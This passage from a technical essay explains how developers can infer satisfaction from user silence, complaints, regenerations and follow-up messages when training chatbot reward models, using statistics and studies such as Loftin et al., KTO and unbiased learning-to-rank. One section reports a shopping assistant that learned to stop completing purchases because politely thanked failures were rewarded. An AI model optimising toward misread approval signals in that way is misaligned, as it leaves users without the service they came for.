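Hui and colleagues found evidence that reporting rates may not stay constant even for one seller. In their data, buyers were more likely to rate a new seller's early sales than later ones, as the model predicts. After a buyer left a negative rating by mistake, and before the buyer withdrew it, other buyers became about four percentage points more likely to rate the seller, and positive ratings increased too. So whether buyers stay silent can depend on what they have already heard about a seller as well as on how the sale went.

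### Trainers who reward, punish or do nothing

Researchers studying eBay had to infer afterward what silence meant. Those who study how people teach machines can observe both the machine's action and the teacher's reaction, and they often know which action was right.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to train a cartoon dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared at one of 12 points around the screen, the dog ran to one of the four edges, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers' model of the trainer has three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. After an action that seems correct, the trainer withholds the reward with probability μ⁺. After one that seems incorrect, the trainer withholds the punishment with probability μ⁻. The chances of silence are then

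$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, these chances are equal and silence is uninformative. A trainer who nearly always rewards good actions but seldom punishes bad ones might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones, so it multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about six. If the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ are swapped, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right.

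Loftin and colleagues sorted training sessions by whether the trainer gave feedback after more than half of the correct actions, and whether the trainer did so after more than half of the incorrect ones. They recruited volunteers from a university and from dog-training groups, and later hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The second set of counts comes from three studies in which the learner appeared as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

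| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to an incorrect action | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

The learner's appearance made no significant difference to the strategy people used. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. This makes sense because many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and ignore the rest. Some people also changed strategy partway through. One participant said they allowed for mistakes early on and began punishing them once the dog had learned the task.

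A learner therefore needs to find out which kind of trainer it has. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm starts with a random guess about the right action for each rat position. It considers every combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻, and gives more weight to those that would make the trainer's past feedback likely if the guess were right. It then revises the guess by choosing, for each position, the action with the highest value of

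$$\alpha\,(\text{rewards} - \text{punishments}) + \beta\,(\text{silences})$$

where the counts are the trainer's past responses to that action in that position. The weight α is positive as long as trainers are right more often than not. The weight β comes from the estimated strategy: positive if this trainer tends to stay silent after correct actions, negative if silence tends to follow mistakes, and near zero if there is little difference. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the guess stops changing. Positions where the trainer has given clear rewards or punishments thus help it interpret silence elsewhere.

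In a study with 43 volunteers, 26 of whom completed at least one session, this algorithm learned the whole task in 50% of sessions. A version that ignored silence did so in 23%. The sample is small, and many participants were dog trainers, whose silence was particularly informative. But the two versions differed only in how they treated silence, so the comparison is a good test of how much using it helps.

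Misinterpreting silence can be much worse than ignoring it. The researchers simulated reward-focused trainers teaching an agent to navigate a grid. The agent needed about 69 steps to identify the goal when it inferred the trainer's strategy, and 153 when it ignored silence. When it assumed that silence meant approval, it failed to learn the correct behaviour in most runs because it treated every unpunished mistake as correct.

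A chatbot that learns from complaints resembles a learner with a punishment-focused trainer. Few people trained this way when they could also give rewards. In the simulations, the algorithm needed only about 15 explicit responses from such a trainer, because the trainer reliably punished mistakes and silence could stand for approval. Most chatbot users report mistakes much less reliably, so they are closer to the inactive trainers, whose strategy Loftin and colleagues call impractical.

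### What teachers mean and what works

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried telling people what their silence would mean. They showed 26 teachers videos of Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts, and asked them to mark actions as good or bad. Without instructions about silence, the teachers marked about 70% of actions and stayed silent on the rest. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it hadn't made a mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The teachers then judged the same videos again, mirrored to look new.

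A learning program used the feedback while it practised the game. When teachers had received no instructions about silence, the program learned better by treating their silence as "good" than as "bad". This was true even when teachers had been told that silence meant "bad".

One explanation is that people tend to stay silent when things are going well and find the habit hard to change. Another, from Cederborg and colleagues, is that most of the actions in the videos were better than random because the researchers had produced the videos by playing the game themselves. Feedback that marked every action as good also worked better than feedback that marked every action as bad, although neither contained any information from a teacher. In terms of Bayes' rule, *b* was low to begin with, so the learner could do well by assuming that unmarked actions were good even if silence hadn't changed the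 odds. Similarly, if most of a chatbot's answers are good, a reward model that treats silence as approval will usually be right, but its accuracy doesn't show that the silent users were expressing approval.

The instructions did affect the feedback. On one of the two boards, the program's average score during learning was 413 when teachers had received no instructions about silence, 371 when they believed silence would count as approval, and 410 when they believed it would count as disapproval. Telling users how a product will treat their silence may therefore make their feedback less useful.

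### Supervisors who don't intervene

Silence is most informative when someone is watching closely and has a strong reason to act. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, consider a human supervisor who watches a self-driving rally car and takes the wheel when it starts to skid. They assume the supervisor leaves the car alone as long as its driving is "good enough" and takes over as soon as it isn't. In the notation used here, this means *t* is 100% and *q* is zero, and silence proves the driving was acceptable.

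Their algorithm learns a cost for each action in each situation from three kinds of evidence. Most of the driving before a takeover must cost less than a fixed threshold. The last stretch before the takeover must cost more than the threshold, because the supervisor needs a moment to react and the mistake probably came before the intervention. While the human is driving, the human's action must cost less than any alternative. A car using this method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control. The method takes silence to mean only that the driving was good enough, even if the supervisor would have driven differently.

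Real supervisors are less consistent. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the damage would be worse. They also have to guess what the robot is about to do. In the model, the chance of intervening is

$$\Phi(\text{expected improvement} - c)$$

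where the expected improvement is how much better the human's action would be than what they expect from the robot, *c* is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the expected improvement is 1 and intervening takes no effort, the supervisor steps in 84% of the time. If *c* is 2, the figure drops to 16%. The robot's action is just as bad in both cases.

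The formula covers two of the four kinds of silence described earlier. When someone doesn't notice an error, the expected improvement is zero, and when complaining isn't worth the trouble, *c* is too high. On four simulated tasks, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method matched or beat the alternatives when each had the same number of interventions. However, the simulated supervisors followed the formula the method assumes, which gave it an advantage it might not have with real people.

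Human supervisors seem to respond mainly to visible trouble. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and they tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action only 52% to 70% of the time, depending on the participant and task. A robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong result may attract less attention, as may a chatbot answer that is fluent but incorrect.

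### The same silence from different people

The examples of supervisors, eBay buyers and dog trainers show that silence can be anything from near-proof of satisfaction to strong evidence of dissatisfaction. Its meaning can vary just as much among the users of one product. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users complain about every bad answer and the other 95% never complain. The overall reporting rate is 5%, as in the first example. If a fifth of answers are bad, a silent user in the first group is certainly satisfied, while a silent user in the second still has a 20% chance of being dissatisfied. A developer who applies the average reporting rate to everyone will estimate that chance at about 19% for both groups, which is nearly right for the second group but far too high for the first.

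The task matters too, because the same person may always report code that fails to run but never report a dull holiday itinerary. The developer needs separate estimates for different users and kinds of task. Loftin and colleagues could estimate each trainer's habits because the trainer saw the same 12 situations repeatedly and could reward as well as punish. Dellarocas and Wood had a rating from the other party to the sale. A log that contains only complaints has neither kind of evidence. Someone who has never complained in a year of use may be delighted with the answers or may have given up on reporting bad ones. The developer needs other evidence to find out which, such as that user's answer to a direct question.

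## How is a reward model trained when only bad responses get labelled?

Developers often train on complaints as if the reporting rate were the same for every user and every answer. We assume for now that it is, to see what such methods get right. In the running example, the worse of two answers to a prompt disappoints 40% of its readers and the better one 10%. Dissatisfied readers complain 5% of the time (*t* = 0.05), and satisfied readers never do (*q* = 0).

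### Treating silence as approval

The simplest recipe is the one described earlier, a classifier that predicts complaints and counts every silence as a 0. If the worse answer is shown 1,000 times, it draws 20 complaints. A classifier that predicts a complaint with probability *g* pays a total penalty of

$$-20\ln g - 980\ln(1-g)$$

which is smallest at *g* = 0.02. With enough data, then, the classifier learns the complaint probability *m*, not the bad-response probability *b*.

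With a constant reporting rate and no false complaints, *m* is *t* times *b*, so the classifier gives the two answers complaint probabilities of 2% and 0.5%. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) proves more generally that a classifier trained this way is off by a constant factor, so it still ranks cases correctly. A few false complaints don't change the order either, provided their rate *q* is constant and lower than *t*. If *q* is 0.5%, the complaint probabilities become 2.3% and 0.95%, which are closer in relative terms but in the same order.

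The wrong scale can still cause problems. This classifier never outputs more than 5%, so a developer who flags answers scoring above 50% will flag nothing. (Elkan and Noto's threshold would be half of *t*, or 2.5%.) Scale also affects policy training. Suppose the reward is minus the predicted probability, the two answers start out equally likely, and the drift penalty β is 0.1. Training on the true values of *b* would produce a policy that gives the better answer 95% of the time, compared with only 54% when training on the complaint probabilities. Dividing the predictions by *t* or making β 20 times smaller fixes this. A developer who tunes β by trial and error may never notice the problem, unless the complaint score is added to other rewards whose scale is right.

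### Resampling rare complaints

Training on a log with so few complaints takes a lot of computation, nearly all of it on silent cases. Political scientists have the same problem with wars. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset with 303,814 records, one for each pair of countries in each year, of which 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. They show that a record of war adds more information to a statistical model than a record of peace, so researchers can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the rest. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, prove a related result for a broad class of classifiers. When events are very rare, accuracy depends on the number of events, and discarding non-events barely reduces it as long as those that remain still far outnumber the events.

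Resampling changes what the classifier learns, however. Keeping one silent case in 50 multiplies the odds of a complaint by 50, and so does the alternative of copying every complaint 50 times. If ρ is the fraction of silent cases kept, the correction is

$$\text{log-odds of } m = \text{log-odds in the sample} + \ln \rho$$

Suppose the better answer is shown 100,000 times and draws 500 complaints. If the developer keeps one silent case in 50, the sample has 500 complaints and 1,990 silent cases, and the classifier predicts a 20% chance of a complaint, or log-odds of −1.38. Adding ln(1/50), which is −3.91, gives −5.29, or a probability of 0.5%, the complaint rate in the full data.

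If the developer samples all silent cases at the same rate, skipping the correction doesn't change the ranking. If the developer keeps more of them for some prompts than for others, each kind of prompt needs its own correction, or responses to the heavily sampled prompts will look better than they are. Either way, the correction only recovers *m*, which must still be divided by *t* to get *b*.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

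Another approach treats responses that drew no complaint as a mixture of good and bad, rather than assuming they are all good. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled learning. In this case, the "positive" class is the bad responses, because they are the ones with labels.

Let π be the overall share of responses that are bad. Let $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ be the penalty on a prediction if the response is really bad, and $\ell_{\text{good}}$ the penalty if it is really good. With full labels, the developer would minimise

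$$R = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell_{\text{bad}}] + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell_{\text{good}}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the responses named in the subscript. The complaints supply the first average, since with a constant *t* they are a random sample of the bad responses. No one has labelled the good responses, so the second average is missing. But the developer can compute the penalty for calling every response good, and that is a mixture of the two groups:

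$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_{\text{good}}] = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell_{\text{good}}] + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ell_{\text{good}}]$$

Solving for the last term and substituting gives

$$R = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell_{\text{bad}}] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_{\text{good}}] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell_{\text{good}}]$$

Every average on the right-hand side can now be estimated from the data. The middle term wrongly penalises the model for rating bad responses as bad when they drew no complaint. The last term subtracts that penalty, estimating it from the responses that did draw complaints. The average over "all" responses must include those that drew complaints. For any fixed model, the estimate is correct on average.

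The formula can nevertheless go badly wrong in training. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) explains that a large neural network can memorise the responses that drew complaints. Suppose that 20% of responses are bad and 1% drew complaints, and that the network gives those that drew complaints a 99.9% chance of being bad and everything else 1%. The formula subtracts the penalty the network would get if the memorised responses were good, which is now huge. The estimated risk comes out at about −1.3, although a real average penalty can't be below zero. On new responses, the network's actual average penalty would be about 0.93, compared with 0.50 if it answered "20%" every time.

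Kiryo and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that the last two terms together stand for a penalty on good responses, which can't be negative:

$$\tilde R = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell_{\text{bad}}] + \max\left(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_{\text{good}}] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell_{\text{good}}]\right)$$

Once the difference falls below zero, lowering it further no longer reduces the estimated error. In practice, the algorithm checks the difference on each small batch of data and, if it has dropped too far, adjusts the network to raise it. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks quickly as data accumulates. Kiryo and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits of both kinds. Error on new digits rose during training with the original estimator but not with the non-negative version.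 Researchers are still adapting the method to data in which the labelled class is rare, as in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026).

### Finding the share of bad responses

The formula requires π, which can't be determined from complaints alone because many dissatisfied users who rarely report can produce the same log as a few who report readily.

Elkan and Noto propose estimating *t* by averaging the simple classifier's output over held-out labelled cases, because a labelled case is certainly positive and so its chance of having a label is exactly *t*. This works when the features determine whether a case is positive, as they nearly do in their application, deciding whether a protein belongs in a specialised database. But it fails when the same answer pleases some readers and disappoints others.

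Suppose the two answers in the running example are shown equally often. The worse one draws 80% of the complaints, so the classifier's average output over complaints is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or 1.7%, while the true *t* is 5%. Dividing the worse answer's 2% output by 1.7% would mean that it disappoints 118% of its readers. Elkan and Noto also mention using the classifier's highest output as the estimate. Here that is 2%, which would mean that the worse answer disappoints all of its readers. This estimate is correct only if some recognisable kind of answer disappoints everyone who sees it.

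Robotics researchers who used positive-unlabelled learning for rewards chose a value for the share of successes in their unlabelled data. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trained a classifier to recognise success in simulated tasks such as picking up a toy banana. Expert demonstrations were the labelled class, and the robot's own attempts were the unlabelled mixture. Earlier methods had counted all of the robot's attempts as failures, which becomes less accurate as the robot improves. Xu and Denil's method learned the harder tasks much better, but it was sensitive to the assumed share of successes. The classifier classified everything as a failure when that share was set too low, and everything as a success when it was set too high. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting, and *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) used the same value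 throughout. Xu and Denil point out that the share should rise during training. For a chatbot, the share of bad responses should fall after each successful update, so an estimate from last month's model may be out of date.

If the reporting rate *t* is constant, the simple classifier ranks responses correctly, and dividing its output by *t* gives the same *b* that positive-unlabelled learning aims to estimate. Both methods need one number from outside the log, so positive-unlabelled learning is mainly useful if the developer can estimate the overall share of bad responses better than the reporting rate.

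### Pairs from regenerations

When a user asks for another attempt, the log contains two answers to the same prompt. A developer can record the second as preferred and train with the Bradley–Terry formula, as with paid comparisons, but this does not solve the problem of silence.

Suppose users regenerate after answer A with probability $m_A$ and after answer B with probability $m_B$, and each new attempt is a fresh draw from the same model. The log then contains A followed by B in proportion to $m_A$, and B followed by A in proportion to $m_B$. If the second answer always counts as the winner, A beats B in a fraction

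$$\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

of their pairs. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit this are $-\ln m_A$ and $-\ln m_B$. The pairs thus contain the same information as the simple classifier, on a logarithmic scale. In the running example, the better answer wins 80% of the time. If another 1% of readers regenerate out of curiosity, whichever answer they see, it wins only 67%.

The order of the answers causes a more serious problem. In paid comparisons, developers can shuffle the two answers so that any bias towards the first or second averages out. They can't do this with regenerations, where the second answer exists only because the user wanted to replace the first. Anything more common in second attempts therefore looks like a sign of quality. If a product's retries tend to open with "Sorry about that, here's another version", the preferred answer will usually contain an apology, and the reward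 model will learn to score apologies highly. If retries run longer, it would learn to favour length in the same way.

The second answer may also be as bad as the first. If 80% of answers to a prompt disappoint, so will 80% of the replacements, and such prompts produce the most regenerations. Developers can reduce this problem by looking at what the user does next. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small model shop online for simulated customers and try again after an attempt judged to have failed. The retry became the preferred half of a pair only if it was also judged and passed. Kongsilp then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. The model had the customer's comment as a hint when it retried, so the retries had an advantage unrelated to order. A chatbot developer could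 also include the opposite cases, in which a user goes back to the first answer and copies it.

### Separate labels for good and bad answers

Complaints usually concern a single answer, with no second answer to compare it to. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training objective for such data. The objective needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response and, like DPO, trains the policy directly. It is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point.

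The method gives each response an implied reward, the logarithm of how much more likely the policy now makes it than the starting model did:

$$r = \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{p_{\text{start}}(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. With σ as the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, the loss is

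$$\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) \ \text{ if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) \ \text{ if undesirable}$$

Training lowers the loss by making desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The loss flattens at both ends, so a response with a very high or very low implied reward has little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, though it can also mean ignoring hard cases that matter.

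The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, the recommended range is

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.3. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining data still outperformed one trained by DPO on the full set of pairs. This is good evidence that the method tolerates imbalance. But the deletions were random, and the labels came from preference datasets, in which someone had judged every response. A complaint log has the opposite imbalance, and if silence counts as approval, many of its "desirable" labels are wrong.

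The running example shows what happens then. Among readers of the worse answer, 2% of the labels are "undesirable" and 98% "desirable", though 40% of the readers were disappointed. From the same starting point, the net push on an answer is proportional to

$$\lambda_D(1 - m) - \lambda_U m$$

Suppose the worse of two answers draws complaints 2% of the time and the better one 0.5%. The net push on each answer is its weighted share of silences minus its weighted share of complaints. With both weights at 1, the push is 0.96 for the worse answer and 0.99 for the better one, so training promotes both almost equally. If the two are equally common, 1.25% of all responses draw complaints, and giving complaints and silences equal total weight means weighting each complaint 79 times as heavily as a silence. The pushes become −0.60 and +0.60, so balanced weights discourage answers that draw more complaints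 than average and encourage the rest.

There is a neat connection with positive-unlabelled learning. With equal weights, the two losses for any response add up to 1. Kiryo and colleagues show that for losses with this property, their original formula simplifies to

$$2\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ell_{\text{bad}}] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_{\text{good}}] - \pi$$

Labelling every response good, then adding the complaints as bad examples with the right extra weight, corrects for the hidden bad responses. In the example, where a quarter of all responses are bad, each complaint should count 40 times. Training then encourages any answer that satisfies more than half its readers, a more lenient standard than beating the average. The algebra holds as long as $z_0$ is treated as fixed in each update, as Ethayarajh and colleagues do.

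### Grades read from follow-up messages

Some developers avoid labelling silence by using only data from users who said something. The most developed example is *WildReward*, a reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on WildChat conversations. In a preliminary sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear view of the previous answer and 17% were negative. For the full dataset, a language model sorted messages into five levels: rejection, correction, unclear, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues looked for unclear messages close to a positive one on the same topic, and relabelled about 12,300 of them as positive. They dropped the other unclear messages.

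The four remaining levels have an order but no natural spacing, since the step from rejection to correction needn't equal the step from engagement to satisfaction. The reward model therefore answers three yes-or-no questions, namely whether the level *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Each has the usual classification penalty, and the score is

$$1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 2.7 out of 4.

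On a test of picking correct answers, the larger model scored 65.6%, ahead of all eight conventional reward models, the best of which got 64.4%. On a test of human preferences it scored 62.5%, behind the best conventional model's 64.6%. With the amount of data held fixed, collecting feedback from ten times as many users gave better results. Peng and colleagues also used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already been through preference training. The reward model scored eight fresh responses to each prompt, and the highest and lowest scoring formed a pair for DPO. This raised the chatbot's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the pairs. Pairs generated in advance by the original chatbot raised it only to 58.6, which supports using on-policy data.

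The labels don't come purely from users, for two reasons. The instructions let the labelling model grade an unclear message by its own opinion of the answer, so some labels are an AI's judgement. The other reason is the correction for justified refusals described earlier, which also lowered the smaller model's accuracy on harmless requests, where answering was right, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

Politeness can also mislead a reward model. Kongsilp trained a small model, mostly on *WildReward*'s labels, to rate customers' reactions, and it rated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. A second version, trained on more varied data and labels from a larger model, still made such mistakes. In five separate runs with simulated customers, Kongsilp used this version to choose which of a shopping assistant's attempts the assistant should imitate. In three of the runs, the assistant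 almost entirely stopped completing purchases after the first night of training, because it had learned from one to three failures for which customers had politely thanked it.

The third version first checks whether the message is a clear verdict on the result, and only then rates how favourable it is. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%. For two weeks, the results of four of the five runs stayed close to those from training on true outcomes, but they had worsened by day 60, when there were few clean examples. Even accurate reading of messages didn't help in a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the task had been done. In that test, 80% of the examples the assistant learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for.

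*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) questions whether anyone can reliably extract such grades from raw conversations and proposes training the chatbot directly on the follow-up messages.

### When the reporting rate varies

A constant reporting rate is unrealistic. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that labelled examples are often the more obvious ones. A formula that returns an error message, for example, will surely draw more complaints than one that silently returns a wrong result. King and Zeng describe a similar problem in medicine. If researchers compare liver cancer patients from a hospital with a random sample of healthy people, they will partly be studying who seeks medical care.

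The damage depends on what the reporting rate varies with. Suppose it differs between users or tasks but is the same for every answer to a given prompt. For example, programmers might report 50% of bad code and travellers 5% of bad itineraries. The simple classifier will then make code look worse than it is, but it will still rank answers to the same coding prompt correctly. Regeneration pairs do better still, because both answers have the same reporting rate *t*, which cancels out of $\ln m_B - \ln m_A$ when there are no false complaints.

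None of the recipes works when *t* differs between answers to the same prompt. One example is the curt and warm answers from the first section, where disappointed readers complained far more readily about the curt one. The table assumes that the two answers are equally common and, for the last row, that 2% of satisfied readers of either answer say something positive.

| Recipe | Curt answer (20% disappointed) | Warm answer (40% disappointed) |
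|---|---|---|
| Silence as approval | 6.8% predicted complaints | 2.6% predicted complaints |
| Positive-unlabelled learning, given the correct overall share of 30% | 43% estimated bad | 17% estimated bad |
| Regeneration pairs, if users regenerate at these complaint rates | Wins 28% of pairs | Wins 72% of pairs |
| KTO with balanced weights, silence as approval | Less likely after training | More likely after training |
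| Grades from clear feedback only | 81% of feedback negative | 68% of feedback negative |

Every recipe produces a reward model that scores the warm answer above the curt one. Supplying the correct overall share of bad responses doesn't help, because positive-unlabelled learning assumes that complaints are a representative sample of the bad responses, and here they come mostly from readers of the curt answer. Discarding the responses that received no feedback doesn't help either, because the people who speak up are a biased sample in the same way.

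*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) replaces the constant rate with the weaker assumption that the chance of a label depends only on certain known attributes. If tone were the only such attribute, and a developer knew that readers report 30% of disappointing curt answers and 5% of disappointing warm ones, the developer could give each complaint about a warm answer six times the weight of one about a curt answer. The developer couldn't learn those rates from the complaint log alone.

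## What does unbiased learning-to-rank offer for missing complaints?

Counting a complaint about a warm answer six times as heavily as one about a curt answer is an example of inverse propensity weighting. A propensity is the chance that a case of a given kind gets into the data. Weighting each recorded case by 1/propensity makes it also represent the similar cases that were never recorded. Search engineers use this method to learn from clicks, in a field called unbiased learning-to-rank. Most of the algebra applies to complaints too, but search engineers can measure propensities with a simple experiment that chatbot developers can't easily copy.

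### Clicks and attention

A result low on a search page gets few clicks partly because few people look that far down. If the search engine ranks results by clicks, whatever it already ranks first gets the most clicks and stays first. An older remedy counts a click as a preference for that result over the ones the user skipped above it. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, point out that such preferences always favor a lower-ranked result over a higher-ranked one, so a program trained on them tends to reverse the ranking.

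Their own method starts from the examination model, in which a user clicks on a result if they look at it and find it relevant. Let $\theta_k$ be the chance that a user looks at position *k*, and $R_d$ the chance that someone who looks at document *d* finds it relevant. Then

$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k \cdot R_d$$

Suppose everyone looks at the top result and 10% of people look at the tenth. If 30% of people would find the top result relevant and 60% would find the tenth relevant, 1,000 searches produce 300 clicks on the top result and only 60 on the tenth. Dividing each count by the probability that a person looks at that result gives 300 and 600, which correctly ranks the tenth result higher.

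The same calculation works in general. Let *C* be 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Since *C* equals 1 with probability $\theta_k R_d$, the average of $C/\theta_k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C}{\theta_k}\right] = \frac{\theta_k R_d}{\theta_k} = R_d$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average, though it may be off for any one sample. A result without a click contributes zero, so the engineer never has to decide whether the user rejected it or didn't see it. But the engineer needs to know $\theta_k$, which must be above zero for every position.

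To measure how often people look at each position, the engineer randomly picks a small share of searches and swaps the top document with the one at position ten. The swap doesn't change the top document's relevance, so if its click rate falls from 30% to 3%, people look at position ten a tenth as often as they look at the top. This ratio is enough to set the weights, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

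### Tests in simulation and on a live search engine

Joachims and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users. They took a Yahoo dataset in which people had rated documents for relevance, and trained a weak ranker on 1% of the ratings to produce the result pages. The simulated users looked at position *k* with probability 1/*k* and clicked on a tenth of the irrelevant results they saw, so about a third of all clicks were mistakes. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted method approached the performance of a ranker trained on all the human ratings. A ranker trained on unweighted clicks did better on small samples but hardly improved with more data, because its error came from bias.

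The live test involved real users of a search engine for scientific articles. For a week, the researchers swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. The lowest examination probability they estimated was about 0.12, relative to the top position. They then trained a weighted and an unweighted ranker on 7,192 clicks from a 21-day period. They compared rankers by interleaving, which mixes two rankers' results on one page and counts whose results get more clicks. The weighted ranker beat the unweighted one on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It beat the hand-tuned ranker already in use on 87, lost on 48 and tied on 83. The samples are small, but the differences are statistically significant.

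### Weighting complaints

For complaints, "bothers to complain" replaces "looks at the result", and "is dissatisfied" replaces "finds it relevant". *C* is now 1 for a complaint and 0 for silence. If satisfied users never complain, *C* equals 1 with probability *b* · *t*, so the average of *C*/*t* is *b*.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's coding answers and 30% of its medical answers are bad. Users report 20% of the bad coding answers, because the code visibly fails, but only 2% of the bad medical answers.

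| | Coding | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers per 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Reporting rate *t* | 20% | 2% |
| Complaints | 200 (2%) | 60 (0.6%) |
| Weight 1/*t* | 5 | 50 |
| Weighted complaints | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The medical answers look more than three times as good as the coding answers when judged by raw complaints, but they are three times as bad after weighting.

The comparison between coding and medical rewards affects training, even though nobody chooses between a coding answer and a medical one. Suppose the reward is minus the complaint probability, and each kind of prompt has two answers that are equally likely before training, one of which disappoints 20 percentage points more readers than the other. With a drift penalty β of 0.02, the trained policy gives the better coding answer 88% of the time but the better medical answer only 55% of the time. Changing β can't fix this,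 because it would strengthen or weaken both preferences together. After weighting, the same gap in quality produces the same gap in reward.

A reward model can use the weights directly in its training penalty. If *g* is its predicted probability that a response is bad, the penalty is

$$-\frac{C}{t}\ln g - \left(1 - \frac{C}{t}\right)\ln(1-g)$$

Silence then counts as an ordinary "good" label. A complaint about a medical answer counts as 50 "bad" labels and minus 49 "good" ones, and the negative labels cancel the "good" labels that silence gives to bad answers. This method is closely related to the positive-unlabelled formula described earlier, and a large network can push the loss below zero in the same way.

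### Subtracting false complaints

When satisfied users complain at rate *q*, the complaint probability is *q* + *b*(*t* − *q*). Rearranging gives an estimator that allows for them:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C - q}{t - q}\right] = b$$

If *q* is 0.5%, the medical answers draw 95 complaints per 10,000. Dividing by the reporting rate alone would give an estimate of 47.5% bad answers. The new formula gives (0.95% − 0.5%) / 1.5%, or 30%. Each complaint now has a weight of about 66 and each silence a weight of −1/3.

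Leaving out the subtraction can even reverse the order of the two categories. If only 5% of medical answers were bad, weighting alone would estimate 29%, compared with 12% for coding answers, which are actually bad twice as often.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, derived this estimator for clicks. People trust search engines, so they click on top results even when those results are irrelevant. In simulations based on earlier measurements of user behaviour, in Oosterhuis's *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022), users click on a completely irrelevant result 65% of the time when it is in first place and 8% of the time when it is in fifth. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that weights alone can't correct for such clicks in general, because the weight needed depends on the relevance being estimated.

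### Getting the reporting rate wrong

Without false complaints, the estimate comes out at

$$b \times \frac{\text{true } t}{\text{assumed } t}$$

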